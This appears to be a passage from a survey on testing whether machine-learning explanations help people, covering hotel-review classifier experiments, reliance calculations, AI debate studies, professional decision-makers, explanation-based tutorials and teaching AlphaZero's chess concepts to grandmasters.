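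Language models are better suited to questions that they can answer from the text they are given. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used GPT-5.2 as a judge to check whether explanations of product recommendations were supported by a verified fact about the product. The researchers chose a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the explanations, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. The judge found that the fact supported 99.2 per cent of the explanations. As a check, the researchers included explanations that didn't mention sustainability, and the judge correctly found no sustainability claims in them.

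Instead of rating an explanation, a language model can use it to predict what the explained model will do with new inputs. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* compares these predictions with the explained model's actual outputs, so even a persuasive explanation gets credit only if it leads to correct predictions.

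## Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions

A researcher can test explanations by measuring people's accuracy instead of asking their opinion. Some people do the task with an explanation, others do it without one, and the researcher scores both groups against the known answers. If the first group gets more right, the explanations were useful. Participants don't need to be good at the task, and those who start near chance have the most room to improve. But it is hard to tell why they improved, because people who do badly on their own can gain a lot just by copying the model.

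### Different kinds of help with hotel reviews

Lai and Tan used this design in 2019. They trained a linear classifier on 80 per cent of the 1,600 hotel reviews, and it labelled 87 per cent of the other 320 correctly. For each kind of help, they recruited 80 workers on Mechanical Turk and had each one judge 20 of the 320 reviews, so that five people judged each review. Workers took part in only one condition, practised on three reviews first and earned an extra two cents for each correct answer.

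Three groups saw an explanation but not the prediction it explained. For the first, Lai and Tan used a single colour to highlight the ten words with the largest weights. For the second, they used a heatmap that shaded words with larger weights a darker blue. Neither display showed whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because that would have revealed the prediction. The third group saw two reviews from the training data that were similar to the one being judged, one genuine and one deceptive. Other groups saw the prediction alone, with an explanation, or with a statement that the classifier was about 87 per cent accurate.

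| What participants saw besides the review | Reviews labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and stated accuracy | 74.6% |
| (Classifier alone) | 87% |

Explanations without the prediction helped only a little. The improvement was statistically significant for both kinds of highlighting but not for the similar reviews. Figures from Berger and colleagues' reanalysis imply that these three groups got roughly 55 to 57 per cent right. Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain depended on the three practice reviews. One of them was a fake in which "my" was highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern later. Lai and Tan therefore thought a tutorial might help more than highlights alone, an idea that the next section covers.

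### How much of the gain comes from copying

Adding the heatmap to the prediction raised people's accuracy from 61.9 to 72.5 per cent. The heatmap may have helped them decide which predictions to accept, or it may have made them accept more predictions, whether right or wrong. Because the classifier was right so often, accepting more of its predictions would have raised accuracy even if the highlights contained no information.

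A short calculation shows which of these happened. Reliance is the share of reviews on which a person's final answer matches the prediction, and Lai and Tan measured 78.7 per cent for the group with the prediction and heatmap. Suppose a person follows a model with accuracy *q* on a share *r* of the reviews, regardless of whether the model is right, and gives the opposite answer on the rest. This person is right after following a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one:

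accuracy = *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

With *q* = 0.87 and *r* = 0.787, the result is 0.685 + 0.028, or about 71 per cent. Participants scored 72.5 per cent, so nearly all of their gain over unaided readers came from relying on the label. Any skill in telling good predictions from bad ones could account for only about one percentage point.

The same figures imply that these participants followed about 79 per cent of the correct predictions and 74 per cent of the wrong ones. All five groups that saw predictions followed the correct ones more often, but the difference was statistically significant only for the group that knew the classifier's accuracy and the group that saw randomly chosen highlights, which couldn't have helped anyone recognise a mistake.

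Lai and Tan tested whether any explanation at all makes people more willing to follow a prediction by highlighting randomly chosen words, as many as in the real heatmap. Reliance with these random highlights was 73.4 per cent, significantly more than with the prediction alone. People who saw only the prediction were 61.9 per cent accurate, which corresponds to a reliance of about 66 per cent by the formula above. Random highlights therefore produced more than half of the increase that real ones did.

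The remaining gap between 73.4 and 78.7 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. Lai and Tan take it as evidence that people got some valuable information from the real highlights. But the real highlights may just have been more convincing, since random highlighting often marks words such as "the" that nobody would take for evidence.

Lai and Tan also falsely told some groups that the classifier was about 70, 60 or 50 per cent accurate. An accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing, so it gave participants no reason to follow the predictions. Yet participants given this figure followed the predictions more often, and got more reviews right, than those who had no information about accuracy. Adding that the classifier "is correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect.

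The false statement helped people only because the classifier was much more accurate than the statement claimed, but a test that counts correct answers would still rate it as useful information. The benefit disappears if the model is poor. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time, people who follow its predictions 78.7 per cent of the time and can't tell the correct ones from the wrong ones would get only 44 per cent right.

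To credit an explanation with more than persuasion, a researcher needs several controls:

- One group should see the prediction without an explanation. Otherwise the benefit of the prediction gets counted as a benefit of the explanation.
- Another group should see random or irrelevant explanations, which measure how much people are swayed by the mere presence of an explanation.
- The researcher should score people separately on the cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. An explanation that helps people judge the predictions should lower their agreement with wrong ones by more than it lowers their agreement with correct ones.

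Scoring people's decisions separately for the model's correct and wrong predictions requires enough wrong predictions. In Lai and Tan's experiment, a participant who judged 20 reviews saw only two or three wrong predictions, which may be why most of the differences between correct and wrong predictions weren't statistically significant.

The model's accuracy is also a useful benchmark. None of Lai and Tan's groups came close to the classifier's 87 per cent accuracy, so every group would have done better by accepting all the classifier's predictions. For ethical and legal reasons, Lai and Tan want people to make the final decision, and they present their results as a trade-off between accuracy and human control.

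### Keeping people's answers separate from the model's

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that doesn't depend on how people react to advice, in which a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the model. For the hotel reviews, they simulated it using the answers of the 80 participants in Lai and Tan's study who had no help.

The procedure was correct about 68.5 per cent of the time. This was 6.7 percentage points better than when people saw the prediction alone, and about the same as when they saw it with random highlights. It was 4.1 points worse than when they saw the prediction with a heatmap, and 6.0 points worse than when they saw it with the stated accuracy.

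The procedure needed a second person for 49 per cent of the reviews, the highest rate in the ten sets of decisions that Berger and colleagues analysed, because the first person was close to guessing and so disagreed with the classifier about half the time. The second person was close to guessing too, so the procedure used about 1.5 people per review and its decisions were less accurate than the classifier's alone.

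Asking a second person worked better elsewhere because people tend to stick to their own answers. Averaged over the ten sets, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, though they resisted wrong advice 80 per cent of the time. A second person who hadn't seen the advice sided with a correct model 71 per cent of the time and against a wrong one 47 per cent of the time. The gain when the model was right outweighed the loss when it was wrong, because the models were right more often than not.

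Berger and colleagues separate two reasons why people use advice badly. They may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or they may accept too little of it overall. For the hotel reviews, they calculate that accepting more advice would have been enough to match or beat their procedure, even if people had become no better at telling good advice from bad. This fits the reliance calculation, because the heatmap and the accuracy statement helped by making people accept more advice.

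Berger and colleagues also checked whether explanations made people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and found no clear pattern in the four sets that included explanations. Their estimates for the hotel reviews are less direct than those for some other sets, because none of Lai and Tan's participants judged the same review both with and without help. Berger and colleagues therefore had to infer how often people changed their minds by comparing the averages of different groups.

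### Showing the case against the prediction

An explanation usually supports the model's prediction, so a reader who sees only that explanation may accept the prediction too easily. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) compare this to a judge who hears only one side. They propose finding a second model that makes the opposite prediction and showing its explanation too.

Reingold and colleagues tested this on the hotel reviews with 178 people recruited through Prolific. The main model was the same kind of linear classifier that Lai and Tan had used, with 87 per cent accuracy, and the second was a small neural network with 79 per cent accuracy. The two models disagreed on 32 of the test reviews. The researchers chose 20 of these, including eight that the main model got wrong, so that they could measure how often people followed its mistakes.

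All participants saw the same reviews and the same predictions from the main model, a warning that it could be wrong, and some general tips for spotting fakes. Each belonged to one of four groups of about 45 people:

- The first saw only the main model's prediction.
- The second also saw highlights of the words that supported the prediction.
- The third saw those highlights along with the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it.
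- The fourth saw highlights from the main model alone, but for words that pointed in either direction.

People who saw the second model's explanation followed the main model's mistakes significantly less often than people who saw only supporting highlights. They also did so less often than the fourth group, which saw evidence for both answers. Evidence for the other answer therefore reduced reliance more when it came with a second model's disagreement. But the experiment doesn't show whether the second model's highlights mattered, because no group saw its prediction without them.

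Reingold and colleagues also expected people to follow more wrong predictions when shown supporting highlights than when shown the prediction alone, but they found no sign of this. Highlights did increase reliance in Lai and Tan's experiment, so the effect may depend on the reviews, the participants or the warning.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups, and Reingold and colleagues conclude that the second explanation reduced overreliance without making people less accurate. But their choice of reviews makes this weak evidence. The main model was right on only 12 of the 20 reviews, so *q* in the reliance formula is 0.6. At that value, people who can't tell correct predictions from incorrect ones lose only four percentage points of accuracy when they lower their reliance from 80 to 60 per cent. With about 45 people per group and 20 reviews each, the experiment could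 easily have missed a loss of that size.

The second explanation may simply have made people distrust the model, which helps only when the model is wrong. Participants' agreement with the main model fell across all 20 reviews, not only on the eight it got wrong, and their stated trust in it was lowest in the group that saw the second model. On an ordinary sample of reviews, where the model is right 87 per cent of the time, the same drop in reliance would lower people's accuracy by about 15 points.

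### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Debate experiments use arguments in words instead of highlights. Researchers ask a judge questions about a story that the judge isn't allowed to read. The researchers know the right answers, but the judge alone can do little better than guess. Two debaters who have read the story argue for different answers and quote passages from it.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. Like most explanations of predictions, this gives the judge only one side. It also solves the main problem with Lai and Tan's design, which is that judges can improve their accuracy just by following more advice. If the adviser is right half the time, the reliance formula gives 50 per cent for every value of *r*, so any score above that means judges can tell good arguments from bad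 ones to some extent.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used both people and language models as advisers and debaters:

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with one adviser | Judges' accuracy with two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 84% |
| Language models | 80% | 78% |

Debate helped judges when people argued (*p* = 0.04), but when language models argued, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. The language models of 2023 were worse at defending wrong answers, so judges often caught them without an opponent's help. Judges were still overconfident in the debates between people. When they gave their answer a probability of at least 95 per cent, they were right only 88 per cent of the time.

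That protection weakens as models become more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in an experiment by Khan and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and were therefore less accurate. Human judges in the experiment were wrong in 22 per cent of consultancies and 12 per cent of debates. The researchers read the transcripts of the wrong decisions and found that the most common cause in consultancies (74 cases) was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The errors in debates mostly had other causes, such as answers that were hard to prove with quotations (26 cases) or that the story only implied (14 cases).

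Debate could help because the judge sees both sides or because each debater can rebut the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a control that separates these explanations, called double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments for both answers but neither adviser has seen the other's. If judges do better with debate than with double consultancy, the rebuttals helped. Reingold and colleagues' third group was closer to double consultancy than to debate, since neither model's highlights responded to the other's.

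Later experiments used questions on which judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading arguments from language models. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs the most.

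*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports less encouraging results from five experiments with 507 people, on questions chosen so that judges wouldn't already know the answer. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, so judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. The researchers also say that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the *p*-value for this comparison was 1.0, so it provides no evidence of an effect. According to the title, weaker AI models acting as judges didn't correct their judgements.

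*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that debate helps weaker AI judges. The judge scores an answer that a stronger model has already given, and no critic has to defend a falsehood, so the task is closer to checking an answer than to choosing between two advocates. The paper also cites a comparison of four ways to supervise a stronger model. Debate was the most successful of the four, but all of them worked less well as the gap in ability grew.

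It's unclear whether debate would help with hotel reviews. In the story experiments, judges can't see the story, so a quotation from it can settle the question. With a hotel review, the judge already has the whole text. If one debater points to "my" and the other points to "bathroom", both are quoting accurately, and the quotations don't help a lay judge choose between them.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this limit in general terms. Its guarantees for a person who questions a language model depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check. A reader who doesn't know which words indicate a fake review would accept false claims about those words nearly as often as true ones.

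### Fraud analysts, dermatologists and journalists

Professionals can do their task without help, so they might be better than lay readers at using an explanation to recognise a model's mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment with three fraud analysts is a good test of this because it included all the comparisons needed to address the reliance problem. The analysts judged 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. The conditions included explanations from TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, which are feature attribution methods like LIME, and irrelevant explanations, which cited features such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

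| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

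The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate but did not clearly change the revenue lost. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per decision. If Amarasinghe and colleagues had compared the explanations only with the purchase details, they would have attributed the score's benefits to the explanations. They point out this flaw in an earlier experiment, in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a prediction and an explanation than with neither, but they were never tested with the prediction alone.

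LIME had both the highest share of correct decisions and the largest loss. The two measures can diverge because Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase's value, and a wrongly refused purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value. About 15 per cent of the purchases were fraudulent, so someone who approved every one would be right about 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

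The analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone, even though they did no better. Their confidence fell again with random or irrelevant explanations, so they evidently noticed the difference, unlike many of Lai and Tan's participants, but this didn't affect their results. The order of the conditions may have influenced how fast they worked, since they saw TreeSHAP first and the random and irrelevant explanations last, when they may have learned to ignore unhelpful information.

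Three analysts are a small sample, but a larger experiment with doctors had a similar result. Berger and colleagues reanalysed data from 116 clinicians who diagnosed skin lesions on their own, then with an AI system's diagnosis, and then with an explanation as well. The clinicians were no more accurate with the explanation than with only the AI's diagnosis, even though they were seeing the lesions for the third time.

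In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) compared lay people with professionals. They asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to rate the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with help from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers had written the system's output themselves and deliberately mislabelled two of the eight items, so it was right 75 per cent of the time. One group saw only the truthfulness ratings, a second also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw the ratings with a short written reason.

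| | Alone | With the simulated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The crowdworkers' gain can't come from copying alone. If people who are right 73 per cent of the time copy answers from a system that is right 75 per cent of the time, without regard to whether each answer is right, their accuracy will fall between those two figures. To reach 82 per cent, the crowdworkers had to reject some of the wrong labels while accepting correct ones. Schmitt and colleagues made this easier by putting the wrong labels on items that were clearly true or false. Both groups followed the wrong labels less often than the correct ones, but the crowdworkers followed the wrong labels more often than the journalists did.

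Written reasons seemed to help the crowdworkers most. With them, the crowdworkers were no longer significantly less accurate than the journalists, but only ten journalists were in that condition, so the comparison could have missed a considerable difference. The journalists' accuracy hardly changed with any version, even though they found the explanations useful.

The written reasons could also give crowdworkers information that wasn't in the news item, because Schmitt and colleagues based them on the kind of justification that fact-checking websites publish. A crowdworker who learned a decisive fact this way could have judged the item better without any prediction.

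## Teaching people with explanations and testing them afterwards

In teaching experiments, researchers measure how well participants do the task alone, show them examples with explanations, and then test them on new examples without explanations. The test also hides the model's predictions, so participants can't copy them. As with assisted decisions, people who start near chance have the most room to improve.

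Scores can still rise for reasons other than the explanations. People may improve with practice, and a tutorial that reveals the right answers could teach them something even without explanations. To attribute the rise to the explanations, a researcher needs one comparison group that gets no tutorial and another that studies the same examples with their correct labels but no explanations.

### Choosing what to teach

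Lai and Tan suspected in 2019 that their three practice reviews had taught people something, and Lai and colleagues followed up a year later with full tutorials on the Ott collection. One tutorial was a page of six written guidelines taken from research papers on fake reviews. For example, fake reviews say more about things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and genuine ones describe the layout of the room. Participants had to keep the page open for at least 30 seconds.

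The other tutorials used ten reviews from the training data. Participants first guessed whether each review was genuine or deceptive. The screen then showed the correct label and the classifier's prediction, with the ten most important words in red or green, and participants couldn't move on for ten seconds.

Lai and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the ten reviews. The simplest was to pick them at random. The second, SP-LIME, comes from Ribeiro and colleagues' paper on LIME and tries to cover as many important words as possible. It gives each word *j* an overall importance,

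*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ),

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the word's importance in review *i*, or zero if it isn't among that review's ten highlighted words. The program then looks for the ten reviews whose highlighted words have the largest total importance, counting each word once. Comparing every possible set of ten would take too long, so it adds one review at a time, always the one that raises the total most. This shortcut always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible total.

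Lai and colleagues devised the third method, spaced repetition, based on research showing that people remember material better if they see it again after a gap. A word counts only if it appears in two of the chosen reviews that are at least three places apart.

Suppose "Chicago" has an importance of 10, "my" 6 and "bathroom" 4. A tutorial highlights "Chicago" in the first and fifth reviews, "my" only in the second, and "bathroom" in the third and fourth. SP-LIME would score these words at 20, because all three appear. Spaced repetition would score them at 10, because only "Chicago" reappears after a long enough gap.

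### A small gain from any tutorial

For the first experiment, Lai and colleagues recruited 480 workers on Mechanical Turk and divided them into six groups of 80. One group had no tutorial. Each of the other five had the guidelines, one of the three sets of examples, or the guidelines combined with the spaced examples. Everyone then labelled 20 new reviews without help and earned five cents for each correct answer.

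All five tutorial groups scored around 60 per cent, higher than the group without a tutorial, but the difference was statistically significant only for the random examples (*p* = 0.007) and the guidelines (*p* = 0.018), not for the combined tutorial (*p* = 0.10) or the other two. Lai and colleagues had registered their predictions beforehand, including that carefully selected examples would beat random ones and that the combined tutorial would be best. The results partly supported their prediction that tutorials would beat no tutorial, but did not support the others.

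No tutorial did significantly better than another, but they may not have been equally good. With groups of this size, two tutorials had to differ by about five percentage points for the difference to be significant. That is roughly how much people improved with a tutorial compared with none, so the effect of how the examples were chosen would have been significant only if it was about as large as the effect of having a tutorial at all.

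Participants overrated the tutorials. Of the 400 people who had one, 73.8 per cent called it useful, although it probably helped them get only about one more answer right out of 20. Their opinions were also a poor guide to which tutorials helped. The combined tutorial was the most popular, with 90 per cent calling it useful, but its benefit was uncertain. The random examples were the least popular, although they had the clearest effect.

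The experiment doesn't show that people learned from the highlights. Every group that studied examples saw the highlights and the correct labels together, so people may have learned just from the labels on the ten reviews. The guidelines are better evidence because they contained no labelled reviews, but they also contained no highlights, and Lai and colleagues wrote them from findings that other researchers had already published.

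Interviews with the 16 students who tried the tutorials suggest why the gains were small. All eight who had read the guidelines remembered and applied a couple of the rules, but the four who had only the guidelines complained that there were too many to memorise. Of the 12 who had studied examples, seven relied on memorising words or matching patterns. Some students invented their own rules, including one who decided that nobody would take the time to write a genuine review longer than five lines.

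### Colours that reveal the prediction

Lai and colleagues thought people might have learned the patterns but been unable to recall them all, so their second experiment offered help during the test. Another 480 workers took the combined tutorial. One group then worked alone, as before, and the others had increasing amounts of help:

- Highlights in a single colour did not clearly improve accuracy (*p* = 0.67).
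- Highlights in red and green raised it from about 60 to about 70 per cent.
- Adding the predicted label, the guidelines and a statement that the classifier was about 86 per cent accurate made no significant difference beyond the red and green highlights.

Lai and colleagues conclude that people who have had a tutorial can do well with coloured highlights alone, without seeing the model's prediction. They see this as a way to keep people in control of the decision.

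A less encouraging explanation is that the colours reveal the classifier's prediction. Red and green show which way the most heavily weighted words push the classifier. In one tutorial example, seven words were red ("ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "i", "my" and "will") and three were green ("on", "that" and "very"), so a participant could tell that the classifier judged the review deceptive without reading it. Comparing the amounts of red and green will usually give the classifier's prediction, but not always, because words outside the top ten also contribute and a few dark words can outweigh several pale ones.

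This explains the results well. Single-colour highlights, which mark the same words without showing which label each one supports, hardly helped. Adding the predicted label to the coloured highlights didn't help much either, as we'd expect if participants could already work out the label from the colours. The classifier was right on 86.3 per cent of the test reviews, so by the reliance formula from the previous section, people who couldn't judge its predictions at all would reach 70 per cent accuracy by following them 78 per cent of the time.

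Participants agreed with the classifier's correct predictions significantly more often than with its wrong ones. This is some evidence that they did more than copy, but it could also happen if they only looked at the colours. A linear classifier tends to make mistakes when its total is close to zero and red and green are more evenly balanced, so a participant who goes by the colours will follow wrong predictions less consistently.

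Lai and colleagues also found it promising that 26 of the 320 people with coloured highlights (8.1 per cent) outscored the classifier on their 20 reviews, compared with two of 480 in the first experiment. Luck probably accounts for much of this. Someone who rejected the classifier's answer at random on 10 per cent of reviews and followed it on the rest would outscore it about 5 per cent of the time.

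A researcher could measure the leak by showing another group the coloured marks with the words blacked out. If that group also reached 70 per cent, the words would have contributed nothing. The tutorial may even have encouraged people to rely on the colours. The classifier happened to be right on all ten selected examples, so participants who noticed this would have learned that the dominant colour was always the answer. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorials failed to establish proper trust in the classifier, partly because models behave differently on training data and new data.

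### Simple and complex models as teachers

The third experiment compared the linear classifier with BERT, a neural network that labelled 90.9 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Lai and colleagues explained BERT's predictions with LIME, which produced red and green highlights, and with attention, the weights that BERT gives to words when it combines information from across the text. Attention weights are never negative, so their highlights had only one colour. For each of the three kinds of highlight, 80 people took a tutorial with spaced examples and 80 didn't. All 480 saw highlights during the test, but not the predicted label.

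People did best with the linear classifier's highlights, reaching about 70 per cent accuracy after a tutorial, and worst with attention-based highlights, even though BERT was the more accurate model. These differences were significant. Training also improved accuracy significantly overall, with gains for all three kinds of highlight. Lai and colleagues conclude that simple models produce more useful explanations.

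The poor result for attention fits the idea that people need to know which label each word supports, whether to understand the word or to work out the prediction. The gap between LIME and the linear classifier is harder to explain, since both used red and green. BERT's important words may have made less sense to people. LIME's colours may also have been a less reliable guide to the prediction, because LIME only approximates what BERT does. Lai and colleagues left out the predicted labels so that BERT's greater accuracy wouldn't influence the comparison, but the colours could have revealed those labels and allowed it to do so anyway.

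The attention groups provide the best evidence that the tutorials taught people something about the reviews. Their single-colour highlights couldn't reveal the prediction, yet people who took the tutorial did better than those who didn't. It is unclear whether the difference came from the highlights or the correct labels in the tutorial.

All three experiments tested people on reviews from the same collection as the tutorial, so participants who learned that "Chicago" signals a fake got credit for it, even if the word has little to do with lying. Lai and colleagues note that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might just be a comparison with another city. They hope that people will recognise such cases and correct the model, but checking this would require testing them on reviews from elsewhere.

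### The AXPLR tutorial

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran a similar experiment in 2022 with 100 people and four kinds of explanation, including AXPLR's. Participants judged ten hotel reviews, went through a tutorial, judged the same reviews again, and judged them a third time with explanations on the screen.

The tutorial didn't improve scores. In one group, the average fell from 5.68 correct answers out of ten to 5.12. This isn't evidence that the tutorial did harm, because if about 25 people guessed both times, a change at least that large would occur about one time in five. Scores rose to about 6.6 when people could see the explanations, and no kind of explanation did significantly better than the others.

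Testing people on the same ten reviews each time keeps the difficulty constant, but it can hide learning, because someone who has already judged a review genuine may repeat that answer without applying what the tutorial taught. A better design would use several sets of reviews and vary their order across participants, so that nobody sees a review twice and differences in difficulty cancel out.

The groups were also too small to detect an effect of the size a tutorial is likely to have. With about 25 people per group and ten reviews per person, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 0.8 correct answers. The tutorials in Lai and colleagues' first experiment raised accuracy by around five percentage points, or half a correct answer out of ten. The lack of improvement is therefore compatible with their result.

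The rise to 6.6 is too large to attribute to chance, but it may be weak evidence of how well people understood the explanations. One participant reported simply counting the red highlights against the green ones. Anyone who did that was reading off the model's prediction, so the last stage of the experiment at least partly measured reliance on the model and did not show what people had learned.

AXPLR's explanations got the highest plausibility ratings on clothing reviews, but they taught people no better than the other explanations did. This fits Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's suggestion that plausibility may be unnecessary for teaching, but supports it only weakly, because no kind of explanation taught people anything measurable. While the explanations were on the screen, participants may have scored about the same with each kind simply because many of them just compared the colours. Any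 method that colours words consistently with the prediction would then work about equally well.

### Rules written by a language model

Many of Lai and colleagues' participants couldn't understand why a word counted as deceptive or genuine, and the researchers suggested that tutorials should help people form hypotheses about why. Language models can now write such hypotheses. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) developed a system that does this and tested its output on people.

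The system begins by showing a language model a few labelled reviews and asking for general rules that distinguish the fake ones. It then has the model use each rule to label further reviews, and gives the rule a score:

score = accuracy + α√(log *t* / *n*).

Here *n* is the number of reviews on which the system has tried the rule, and *t* is how far the process has got. The second term favours rarely tried rules, so that a good rule doesn't drop out after an unlucky start. The constant α, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.5, controls the size of this bonus. When the best rules fail on enough reviews, the model writes new ones based on those failures. In a version called HypoRefine, the model also revises the rules using summaries of published research.

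For the test with people, Liu and colleagues chose the three rules whose removal most reduced the accuracy of the language model using them. One rule for hotel reviews was that genuine reviewers mention both good and bad aspects of their stay, with specific examples. The others concerned exact dates or circumstances and detailed descriptions of the room. A second task was to distinguish stories written by people from stories written by GPT-4o-mini. According to the rules for this task, human writing has, among other features, a more conversational tone and more grammatical errors. The experienced freelancers in Russell and colleagues' experiment had also noticed grammatical errors in human writing.

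Liu and colleagues recruited 60 people through Prolific and gave half of them the rules. After removing those who ran out of time or failed attention checks, they had 22 people with the rules and 25 without. Each participant judged 14 texts.

| Task | Without rules | With rules | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 57.1% | 64.6% | 0.04 |
| AI-written stories | 58.9% | 73.1% | 0.01 |

This was assistance, because people read the rules and then applied them, and Liu and colleagues never tested them again without the rules. But it avoids the main problem with assistance, which is that people can simply copy a prediction. Coloured highlights point to an answer for one review, while a rule such as "genuine reviews describe the room in detail" is the same for every review, so participants still have to read each review and decide whether the rule fits.

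The size of the gains is uncertain. With a *p*-value of 0.04 for the hotel reviews, the real improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points. Liu and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They also gave the other group nothing to read, so some of the improvement may have come from reading more carefully after seeing any set of rules. A third group with plausible but useless rules would show how much. This would be especially informative because every participant who received the rules called them helpful, and people also say this of tutorials that do little for them.

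The study also compared how plausible people found the rules with how useful the rules were. Liu and colleagues asked 30 people with graduate degrees in social science to read summaries of existing findings on deception, then rate the plausibility of rules from three sources on a scale from one to five. To test usefulness, they had two language models use the full sets of rules to label hotel reviews from several cities and websites.

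| Source of the rules | Plausibility | GPT-4o-mini's accuracy | Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypoRefine | 4.21 | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| NotebookLM | 3.65 | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| HyperWrite | 3.32 | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| No rules | – | 55.5% | 62.9% |

The rules from two commercial assistants, Google's NotebookLM and HyperWrite, came from published research or general knowledge and were not tested on labelled reviews. The raters recognised the best source, which is some evidence that well-informed people can judge general rules even on a task that is hard for lay readers. But they preferred NotebookLM's rules to HyperWrite's, although both models were less accurate with NotebookLM's rules than with HyperWrite's or with no rules at all. Liu and colleagues also showed the raters only five hand-picked rules from each source.

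Reviews from other cities test the rules better than more reviews from Chicago would, but a classifier could still be recognising the source of the text. The researchers collected these reviews using the same procedure as for the Ott collection, so the fake and genuine reviews could differ in ways other than honesty.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a newer system that runs statistical tests on its own hypotheses. The system found that deceptive hotel reviews used more intensifiers, such as "very" and "extremely", and that truthful ones contained more numbers, including exact prices. The paper lists the second finding as novel, although Ott and colleagues had already included prices among the signs of a genuine review. Researchers could use such tests to choose rules that hold in the data before teaching them, but a valid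 rule may still be too weak or too hard to apply to help a reader.

### AlphaZero's chess concepts

Teaching experiments can also work with experts when the model is better than any of them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

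Schut and colleagues measured the grandmasters' performance instead of asking them to rate AlphaZero's ideas, because ratings would have had the same flaw as lay readers' ratings of highlights on hotel reviews. AlphaZero plays better than the grandmasters, so a move that looks wrong to them may be a mistake or may be something no person has understood yet.

They searched AlphaZero's internal representations, the numbers it computes when it analyses a position, for concepts that were both new and teachable, without deciding in advance what the concepts should be. A concept found this way has no name or written description, so they taught it through examples, each a chess position with AlphaZero's solution. This resembles Lai and colleagues' example tutorials, except that the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common.

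The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then studied puzzles with solutions, and finally solved more puzzles. According to *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), an earlier version of the study, each grandmaster received between 36 and 48 puzzles in total. All four solved more puzzles after studying the solutions than before.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain why all four grandmasters improved. If each had 12 to 16 puzzles in each phase and learned nothing, all four would still improve about 3% of the time. But this assumes that the puzzles were equally hard before and after the teaching, and easier puzzles in the last phase would have raised everyone's score. The study had no untaught group, so it can't separate the effect of the teaching from any difference in difficulty or from the benefit of getting used to this unusual kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe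 the study as preliminary and small.

The study also had no group that saw other strong moves by AlphaZero, chosen without regard to any concept. This comparison matters because Lai and colleagues' random examples did at least as well as their carefully selected ones. The grandmasters may have improved from studying AlphaZero's play in general, and the method of finding concepts may have added nothing.

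The puzzle solutions came from AlphaZero, so a higher score means that the grandmasters chose its moves more often. This is a reasonable measure of learning in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than they are. The hotel review classifier, however, is wrong about one time in seven and may depend on quirks of the review collection, so people could learn to agree with it without getting better at recognising fakes. A researcher would need to measure agreement and recognition separately.

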